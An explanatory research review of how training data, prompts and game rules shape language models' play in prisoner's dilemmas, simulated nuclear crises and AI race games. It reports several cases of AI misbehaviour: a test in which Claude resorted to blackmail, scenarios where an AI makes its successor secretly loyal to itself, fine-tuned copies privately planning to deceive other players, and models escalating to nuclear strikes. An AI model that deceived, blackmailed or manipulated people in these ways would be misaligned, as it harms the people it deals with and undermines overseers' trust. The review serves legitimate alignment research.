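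Changing a game's wording while keeping its incentives gives a clearer test. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), cooperated in every round, although defecting always scored more within a round. They still did so when the prompt left out the game's name but called the moves Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

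The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, behaved differently. It cooperated only 2% of the time in the named game, but about half the time on average when the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that its defection depended on recognising the game. Its low cooperation rate in the named game therefore may not show that it understood the payoffs.

They also measured which move this model favored after each layer of the network. With the usual labels, it leaned toward defection for about three quarters of the layers, then swung sharply toward cooperation, and the final layer reversed most of that swing. The late swing disappeared when the labels were neutral. A similar pattern was present before the model was trained to follow instructions, so later training didn't create it.

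These results show that wording associated with past texts can outweigh the payoffs, but the larger models were not necessarily recalling research on the prisoner's dilemma, because "cooperate" is an attractive word in almost any text. The move names Safe and Unsafe in the AI race game of Pham and colleagues could influence models in a similar way. The four models also date from 2024, and the three larger ones cooperated much less when they reasoned before choosing.

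### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers can test whether what a model reads changes how it acts by training otherwise similar models on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with writing about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

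The researchers then posed 4,174 scenarios, each offering a misaligned action and an aligned one that respects human intentions and oversight. Claude wrote the scenarios from AI safety texts, including *AI 2027*. In one based on that story, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the older AI's goals. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to see whether the effects would spread to them.

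| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents had not covered. The effect of stories about misbehaving AI was small and did not extend to new situations, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many such stories.

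Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. All four versions went through the same post-training, and the researchers tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with added aligned stories 9%, a gap of 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training. The model with added misaligned stories chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one, so training on stories about a behavior does not always make the finished model more likely to show it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

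This is strong evidence that descriptions of AI in training data can change what a model chooses when it answers as an AI, but the experiment didn't test play in an AI race. Each question offered two answers and took a single turn, with no rival, payoffs or consequences. The models also answered as AI assistants, whereas a simulated player in a race game usually plays a company or a country. A model might learn from stories how an AI behaves without acting that way when it plays a chief executive. The models were also far smaller than the ones researchers now use as players, and each version was trained only once because of the cost, so the experiment couldn't show how much results vary by chance.

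Anthropic has given a similar explanation for why its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a test. The company said it believes the source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). According to The Next Web (2026), the test resembled the premise of such stories, and Claude did what the stories described. The results of Tice and colleagues make this explanation more plausible, but they cannot show what caused the behavior of a much larger model.

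### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have added or removed texts about AI races or arms races in a model's training data and then observed the model in a game. The closest is *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), which changed what a model had read about people. The researchers wrote matched sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents, based on the same 1,625 situations in which someone uses an AI assistant. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. Two further sets described users who pursued legitimate personal goals or simply wanted to finish a task. The researchers then gave a separate copy of Qwen3-32B additional training on each set.

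The copies then played games that the documents never mentioned. In one, five players shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so each player could take 10 tons a month forever. Groups made up only of the original model lasted the full 12 months. The researchers then replaced one of the five players with a copy that had read about exploitative users. In all 15 games the fish ran out early, and each time the copy privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. When the copy had instead read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

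In a trust game, a player could send up to $10 to a partner, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. The copy trained on exploitative users had learned to distrust people in particular. When the partner had a long record of returning little, the copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on the stories of misaligned AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. That copy damaged the shared lake less often and rarely planned to deceive anyone, so the effect depended on what the texts described, not just on whether they included bad behavior. A 1% dose was enough to change the model's stated beliefs about users.

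However, the results do not fit a simple rule that models act out what they read. Groups made up only of copies that had read about helpful users lasted the full year in just six of 15 games, while groups of the original model always did. The extra training may have damaged their play in ways unrelated to its content. Both trained copies, including the one that said it trusted people less, also sent more money than the original model did to strangers with no record.

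Even so, this is closer to an AI race than the experiment on AI behavior is. Stories about races also describe what others want and how they will act, and a player may bring those expectations into a game.

An experiment on race texts could use the same method. Researchers would write matched documents about the same invented companies, technologies and crises. One set would show rivals accelerating whenever they could, another would show them holding back when the danger was high, and a third would not describe their behaviour. The researchers would train separate copies of an open model on each set, repeating the process several times. They would train one more copy on the same amount of unrelated text to reveal any damage from the training itself.

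*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how to implant beliefs in models with invented documents. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly mattered more than whether they were realistic or seemed to come from a credible source. A set of race stories that was more consistent or direct than another could have a larger effect for that reason alone.

All the copies would then play RAND's race game, with neutral names for the moves. Under the payoffs invented earlier for that game, accelerating is always better when the shared cost is 1. If a copy that has read about restraint holds back more than the others, its reading has outweighed the payoffs. When the cost is 3, the best move depends on what the rival will do. A copy that has read about relentless rivals may expect its rival to accelerate and sensibly do the same. Its reading would then have changed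 its forecast of the rival's move, but not its response to incentives.

The researchers could separate these effects by telling players that the rival has already chosen to hold back. Accelerating then earns 5 and holding back earns 6. If the copy trained on racing stories still accelerates more often than the others, the reason cannot be that it expects the rival to accelerate.

Such an experiment would show what race stories can do to a model, but not how much existing models have learned from the mixed and contradictory writing already in their training data. To measure that, researchers would have to filter the writing out and retrain from scratch. Each model Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, even though the models were small. Adding text takes less computing, since they found that documents introduced in the last tenth of training produced most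 of the benefit.

### The same crisis in another language

Changing the language a game is played in is a less direct test, but it doesn't require training the model. Writing about war differs between languages, so if a model's moves change with the language while the payoffs stay the same, the training data is one likely reason. The evidence here comes from simulated military crises, not AI race games.

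Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a conflict. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were evenly matched, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less in Japanese when the country was far ahead, but five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

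The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test that used the same English prompt throughout, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up moral duty or the deaths of millions, though neither was in the prompt.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing carries the memory of the atomic bombings. Yet the Japanese word for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 written explanations. If such writing influenced the players, they did not cite it, and a search of their reasoning for quotations would have missed the influence.

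The explanation is incomplete too, because French prompts also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when it was far ahead, and France has no comparable history. Claude translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed, although Gemini also responded to the Japanese version.

A second study found that changing the language did not make models consistently more or less threatening. For *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) invented a maritime dispute based on the one between Turkey and Greece and had six models play it together, ten times in English and ten in Turkish. Another model scored how threatening their statements were. In Turkish, Llama 4 became more threatening, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 became less so. The other nine of 12 comparisons showed no reliable difference after a correction for running so many tests. With ten games per language, the tests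 would have detected only large effects.

If all the models had absorbed one story from Turkish writing about the dispute, they would probably have moved in the same direction. But each model always played the same country or institution, with Llama 4 in the part based on Greece, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the role. Each player was also reacting to what the others said in Turkish.

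### Tracing a move to its source

A more direct approach would be to search the training data for the documents behind a player's explanation. This is partly possible for a few open models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the entire training data of the OLMo models and finds word-for-word matches with a response within seconds. If a player justified acceleration with a sentence from a published scenario, the tool could find it. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the move, and a player may retell a story in new words, which the tool would miss. In historical wargames, moves can also reveal the source because players sometimes follow the real course of events, but an AI race has no such history for comparison.

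Influence functions are a statistical method for finding causes rather than matching words. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had been missing from its training. To check such estimates, *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without documents that have a chosen property. The documents the method picked out were relevant on average but did not always have that property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data.

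Tracing a model's behaviour to stories about AI races would be particularly hard. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so that the researchers know exactly which documents contain them, and reports that tracing works less well when several documents repeat the same information. News articles, forum posts and podcasts have all retold *AI 2027*, which itself draws on older ideas about arms races. Removing any one of these texts from the training data might change almost nothing, even if together they had taught the model to expect a race. Outsiders cannot attempt this kind of tracing with Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the developers do not release the training data.

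## Why do simulated players escalate in nuclear crises?

When researchers can't trace a move to its source, they can still change other conditions and see how play changes. Simulated nuclear crises provide the most evidence of this kind. They resemble AI races because each side can gain by being bolder than its rival, while both risk a disaster. Language models often escalate in these games, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is what the models have read, their post-training or the games themselves.

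### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time play all eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers told the players that their actions would have real consequences. All five models tested escalated. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

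*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human benchmark. It asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president on a crisis with China near Taiwan, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. Some of the differences were aggressive, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o being more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon handle targeting. But all three models were also more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, so even these older models were not consistently more aggressive.

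### Payne's tournament

The main evidence that newer models escalate is Payne's 2026 tournament. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

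Payne adapted the 30 options from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which had 44 rungs. Eight are concessions, one returns all forces to their positions before the crisis, and 21 increase the pressure. Each option has a hidden number. The player who chooses the option with the higher number in a turn gains territory, usually in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points wins the game.

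Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and in 40 turns neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A player deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No player chose a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest option any player chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

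The 95% figure makes the play sound more extreme than it was. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game, and a single strike by either side was enough for the game to count toward that figure. Six of the 30 options are at or above the line for tactical nuclear use, so players choosing at random would usually cross it within five turns. Two of those six are threats, so the count may include a few games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

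Random accidents also escalated some moves. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the 46 accidents could only make moves more aggressive, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive move. The post also notes that no model took options at or above tactical nuclear use in more than 11% of its moves.

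The lack of concessions is harder to dismiss. Players choosing at random would have conceded about a quarter of the time, but the models never conceded in roughly 650 choices.

### Did the play support Schelling, Kahn and Jervis?

Payne concludes that the games support several classic theories of strategy, but some of that support comes from the game's design, which Payne based on those theories.

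| Theory | What Payne observed | What the game already contained |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling: threats work when rivals believe them | Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games and mentioned credibility about nine times a game | Separate signals and actions, and a request each turn to assess the rival's credibility |
| Kahn: the side readier to escalate gains leverage | Claude beat both other models in every game without a deadline by climbing higher, sooner | Kahn's ladder, and a rule that gives territory to the higher rung |
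| Jervis: leaders misread each other, and hostility spirals | Players sometimes badly underestimated their rivals, and Claude described a spiral | Hidden simultaneous moves, and accidents that only one side knew about |
| Power transition theory: rising powers act before their chance passes | Players spoke of a closing window in every game of this type | A scenario that told the rising power this was its moment |

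The reasoning is most circular in Kahn's case. Payne writes that the results validate Kahn's central insight about leverage, but the scoring rule guarantees that the more aggressive side gains ground. The result would have been the same if the players had never read Kahn, or if Kahn had been wrong about real crises. The games do show which models took advantage of the rule.

In the power transition games, the players may have been repeating their instructions. Claude wrote that the scenario contained the words "this opportunity may not come again." A player can quote its prompt without having learned anything about rising powers in training, so researchers need to rule out repetition of the prompt before they look for ideas repeated from the literature.

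Some of the players' reasoning probably came from training. The prompts mentioned rungs and escalation control, but not Kahn's ideas about firebreaks, the thresholds that leaders hesitate to cross. The players reasoned about firebreaks anyway. Payne suggests they worked this out from the situation, but elsewhere attributes their strategic skill partly to the strategic literature they have encountered. Claude also used the textbook term when it called one crisis a "classic security dilemma spiral."

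Payne responds to the objection that the Cold War setting primed the players by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles. Payne adds that players copying the Cold War would be expected to manage escalation carefully and stop short of nuclear use. This is a good argument that the players weren't repeating Cold War history, but a weaker one that they weren't repeating Cold War strategic writing, because strategists wrote at length about using nuclear weapons, and Payne notes that much of this writing treated tactical ones as usable.

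Other results contradict the theories. After one side made a nuclear move, including threats, the other backed off only 25% of the time. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, even though each side rated the other as highly credible. A player repeating textbook deterrence theory would expect believable threats to work, so repeating that theory cannot by itself explain the play. But these results are only weak evidence against the theory, since any player who backed down lost territory under the rules.

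The biggest problem for the idea that players only repeat what has been written is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and rarely crossed the tactical line. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the line every time. Its training data was the same in both cases. The deadline may not be the whole cause, because those scenarios also had more alarming instructions, including that success required "decisive nuclear action" in one and that "all options must be considered" in another. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

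### Is the cause the literature, the training or the game?

Panda and Reddie suggest that simulated players escalate because of the writing on strategy in the models' training data. The standard texts are about threats and resolve, and studies of nuclear decisions mostly concern situations in which leaders are already considering nuclear use. Far fewer authors have written about how to stop a nuclear war after a limited strike, or how to live with defeat when the alternative is worse. This would explain why no player made a concession. They consider this explanation plausible but acknowledge that nobody knows how much different training texts influence a model.

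An older result fits their account. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4-Base, which had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training in which developers reward answers that people prefer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four. We would expect this if the texts make models more likely to escalate and post-training makes them less likely to. However, models without post-training also follow instructions less reliably, so some of GPT-4-Base's extreme moves may have been noise.

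A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. Its escalation scenarios placed different countries in the same situation. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Since only the country's name changed, the difference must come from what the models associate with each country. It is not necessarily a mistake, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

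Payne puts more weight on post-training, but mainly to explain restraint. On this hypothesis, RLHF made GPT-5.2 strongly reluctant to escalate, though the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. Even then, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne cannot prove the hypothesis from outside OpenAI. Still, models differ so much in identical games that shared training text is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the repeated security dilemma of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Claude Sonnet's. Touchent found an even wider gap. In English, with their own side level or ahead, GPT-5.2 always launched a nuclear strike and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

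League and Dawson suspect that players escalate because of how the game is set up. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third test, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

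League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot show which explanation is right. Still, if nuclear use had been 95% likely in their game, even three peaceful runs in a row would have had only a 1-in-8,000 chance. Their game therefore differs from Payne's in some way that affects nuclear use, but both the goals and the format of the moves differ. The format stayed the same across their three tests, so it cannot explain why the third led to nuclear use. The new goal is the obvious candidate, though if Red kept its new weapons, the combination of the two may have mattered.

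GPT-5.2 escalated much more in some games than in others. Since its training was the same throughout, the differences must largely come from the games and prompts. It used or threatened nuclear weapons at or above the tactical line in all of Payne's deadline games. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, in which a strike always won and the model was told that the country's leaders expected victory. Yet in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation.

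Part of the contrast arises because Jensen and colleagues report a rate per answer, while Payne reports a rate per game. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision would have a 47% chance of using them at least once in 31 decisions, which is still only half of Payne's figure.

These explanations can all be true at once. A goal that rules out compromise might lead a model to draw on coercive strategies described in its training data, while post-training determines how much pressure it takes for the model to use them.

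### What happens when researchers change the game or the prompt

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* makes the cleanest changes to a game's structure. In each period, a player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. Each condition had 80 games, 20 with each of four models.

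| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |

Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period, before either side had provoked the other. Claude Sonnet started none of the 52, but all of its games ended in war when the players knew how long the game would last. A model's restraint in one game therefore does not reliably predict what it will do when the rules change.

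Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with different prompts, using a small model, Mistral 7B. They measured escalation with a score that assigns 60 points to a nuclear strike and minus 2 to a peace initiative. When they asked players to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average score fell by 57% and players launched no nuclear strikes. Asking players to balance their objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%.

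Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the prompt reduced escalation by only 8%. This doesn't show that the literature has little influence, because a few sentences in a prompt are very different from thousands of documents in training. The summary was also mostly about signaling and misperception, so it didn't supply the missing writing on how to back down.

The most surprising result was that setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, close to zero cut escalation by 48%. What the model had read, the goals and the menu stayed the same. A more random player chooses unlikely options more often, and a single nuclear strike adds a lot to the escalation score, so some of what researchers measure as escalation may be noise. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used one small model and ten runs per condition.

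More alarming language increased escalation less than might be expected. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear threats and strikes by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Payne's scenarios used similar language but also included a score that rewarded escalation. The comparison somewhat supports League and Dawson's suspicion that players' goals contribute to escalation, although Jensen's single question puts less pressure on a model than a losing position after ten turns.

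Jensen and colleagues also tested whether their menu forced models into choices they would not otherwise make. When they added "None of the above," models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed resembled a listed option, and only one included a nuclear element. A menu can distort play, but in this test it did not hide a large preference for war or peace.

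Instructions to avoid escalation do not always work. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without three priorities from the president, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when given the priorities. The first two, to protect American service members and the carrier group, may have made shooting first look prudent.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

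League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single fixed version of one model. Half of the players would receive a goal and half would set their own. Within each group, half would choose their moves from a menu and half would describe them freely. This would answer the question their own tests left open.

Free moves need an adjudicator, and a language model that adjudicates them may add escalation of its own. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation through adjudication among the ways such games can fail. To avoid this, the researchers could have people match each free move to the nearest option on the menu, without knowing which condition the game belongs to. The same software would then resolve every game.

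The proposed experiment also doesn't test the effect of the scoring rule. In Payne's game, a player who backs down loses territory, whatever its stated goal. A second version could reward both sides for mutual restraint, for example by resuming trade when neither is threatening the other. If players made concessions in that version, Payne's result would be stronger evidence about the rule than about the models.

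Even with these additions, an experiment on one finished model cannot separate the effect of its pretraining text from the effect of its post-training, because the experiment varies neither. Researchers would need an open model that they can train themselves.

| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What a difference in play would implicate |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, the menu or the scoring rule | The model | The game |
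| Added training texts about crises, which end in either coercion or compromise | The game and the post-training | The literature |
| The post-training, starting from the same pre-trained model | The game and the pre-training texts | The post-training |

The researchers should also combine the changes, because an experiment that changed one thing at a time would miss effects that depend on both the literature and the game. Suppose a copy trained on coercive texts escalates only when its goal rules out compromise, and a copy trained on stories of compromise does not escalate even then. Neither the literature nor the game alone would explain the escalation.

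Panda and Reddie recommend that strategists write more about restraint. That recommendation would look much less promising if added stories of compromise had no effect on concessions.

### What carries over to games about AI races

A test of RAND's race model has to give the players the model's payoffs, but in an open role-play, telling a company's player to reach AGI first already supplies much of the motive for racing. League and Dawson's tests are a reason to run the same game with players who choose their own aims. If those players race only when told to win, the game shows what follows from wanting to win, but it doesn't show how much real companies want to.

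Whether players know when a game will end also matters. In the repeated version of RAND's model, nobody knows which round AGI will arrive in, and this uncertainty helps make restraint possible. A simulation that announces its last turn removes that uncertainty. Judging by the security dilemma games, that change alone could make cautious players race, and an observer might mistake the result for a finding about AI companies.

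Race games also need to give players realistic ways to slow down. A company might be able to delay a release, accept inspections or share safety research, but players have little reason to do so if the score counts only progress toward AGI. Payne's games are a reason to record how often players choose these options when they are behind, since the total absence of concessions in those games was more revealing than the rate of nuclear use.

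*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes research that follows up on the nuclear crisis games with more concrete scenarios, including a US–China crisis over Taiwan in 2030, because abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. The same argument applies to games about AI companies. But using real names creates another difficulty, because a name alone can change a model's choice, as the results for North Korea and the United States show. Researchers can measure this effect in a race game by swapping the names of the countries or companies while keeping each position's resources and payoffs the same.

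Escalation rates in simulated nuclear crises do not apply to AI race games. A nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable act that nearly all writing treats as a catastrophe, while a company can cut corners on safety through many small decisions that each look reasonable. Models that tend to avoid launching missiles might therefore still shorten a round of safety testing.

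## How do models play an AI race game that people have also played?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of people to play an AI race game online. A month later, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared the results with how seven language models played the game. The game builds on a race model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which was published early enough that it could be in the training data of all seven language models. The human results appeared in July 2026, almost certainly too late to be in that data.

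### The rules

Each player runs a company in a technological race against one rival. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move takes the company one step forward and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. Each round also pays the player a small amount that depends on both moves:

| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
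| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development is therefore faster and pays more in every round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't save an Unsafe move for it. The company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

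The cost of Unsafe moves comes at the end. A company that wins or ties suffers a setback with probability

maximum risk × (number of Unsafe moves ÷ number of rounds).

A setback wipes out everything the company has earned, including the prize. The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, and the players know which. A company that finishes behind faces no setback and keeps what it earned in the rounds.

Each player's risk falls only on that player, whereas the cost in RAND's race model is shared. The game can therefore show how players respond to a rival and to a risk they create for themselves, but not whether they would slow down to prevent a catastrophe that hits everyone.

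### What one Unsafe move is worth

In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize, or 59 in total, at no risk.

If one of them goes Unsafe once, that player finishes with 9.5 steps to the rival's 9 and wins the whole prize. The rounds pay 8 × 1 + 2.4 = 10.4, which brings the winner's total to 110.4. The chance of losing it to a setback is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, so the winner's expected earnings are 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99. The rival, who still plays Safe every round, gets 8.6.

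A second Unsafe move against this rival would lower expected earnings to about 89, because it adds only 1.4 to the winnings but doubles the risk. The table gives the first player's expected earnings over nine rounds for several combinations.

| First player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
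| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A player who always plays Safe gives up about 40 points against a rival who is certain to stay Safe. Always playing Safe also does badly against an Unsafe rival. If the maximum risk is 90%, the player does better against that rival by playing Safe once and Unsafe from then on, which leaves the player's company half a step behind and so never exposed to a setback.

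Staying Safe is easier to justify against a rival who copies the player's last move, because the rival will answer an Unsafe move with another, which can close the gap. Two players who copy each other and start Safe will stay Safe to the end. A player who makes only Safe moves could therefore be afraid of retaliation, following a rule against cutting corners, or failing to do the arithmetic.

The 10% condition is unusual because two companies that always cut corners earn slightly more than two that never do. Always cutting corners leaves the pair worse off only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

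### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. The prize was worth £2. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing, and 27 had to leave after failing it five times. The instructions described companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI, so participants' ideas about AI races in particular probably influenced their play less than they would in a game about OpenAI and DeepSeek.

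From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90%. The researchers then added the 10% condition, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

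After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals' moves. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. People who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more often later.

Some pairs played Unsafe more than others, which may explain part of the link with the rival's last move. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. They also warn that none of these estimates isolates cause and effect, because a rival's move is a response to everything that happened before it.

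The evidence on falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker still. In the most detailed analysis, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just played Safe. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' opening moves. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people answer Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves, but only weak evidence that trailing companies take more risks.

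### What the theory predicted

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, which serves as a benchmark for both people and language models. In the model, each of 100 players uses one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Players occasionally switch strategies at random, but they tend to switch to ones that earn more, so successful strategies spread over time.

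Pham and colleagues predict that at a maximum risk of 10%, the population ends up almost entirely Unsafe, with players choosing Unsafe 99.2% of the time. At 60%, players who open with Unsafe and then copy their opponent take over, and because they mostly meet each other, they still play Unsafe 98.0% of the time. At 90%, players who open with Safe and then copy their opponent take over, and Unsafe play falls to 1.9%.

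The theory predicts almost no change between 10% and 60% and a collapse between 60% and 90%. But in the human data, the only change came between 10% and 60%.

The model fits people's choices better when it includes much more randomness. In the version that makes the sharp predictions, a player who compares two strategies is almost certain to switch to one that earns 50 points more. In the best-fitting version, the probability is only about 62%. The researchers found this setting by comparing the model with the data, and they chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. The fit therefore shows that the theory can accommodate human behavior, but it is not a successful prediction.

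The 10% condition is a partial exception. The researchers added it because a revised model had suggested that the difference would be clearer at low risk, and a difference did appear.

### How seven language models played

In the comparison by Pham and colleagues, each language model played ten races against a copy of itself at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. People chose it 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose it most often, ranging from 73% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

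The models also responded very differently to risk. Pham and colleagues give rates by risk level for five of them. These rates cover whole races, while the human figures exclude the opening round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
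| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk. The Gemini models played more carefully as the risk rose, but at 90% risk they were still far less careful than the theory predicts.

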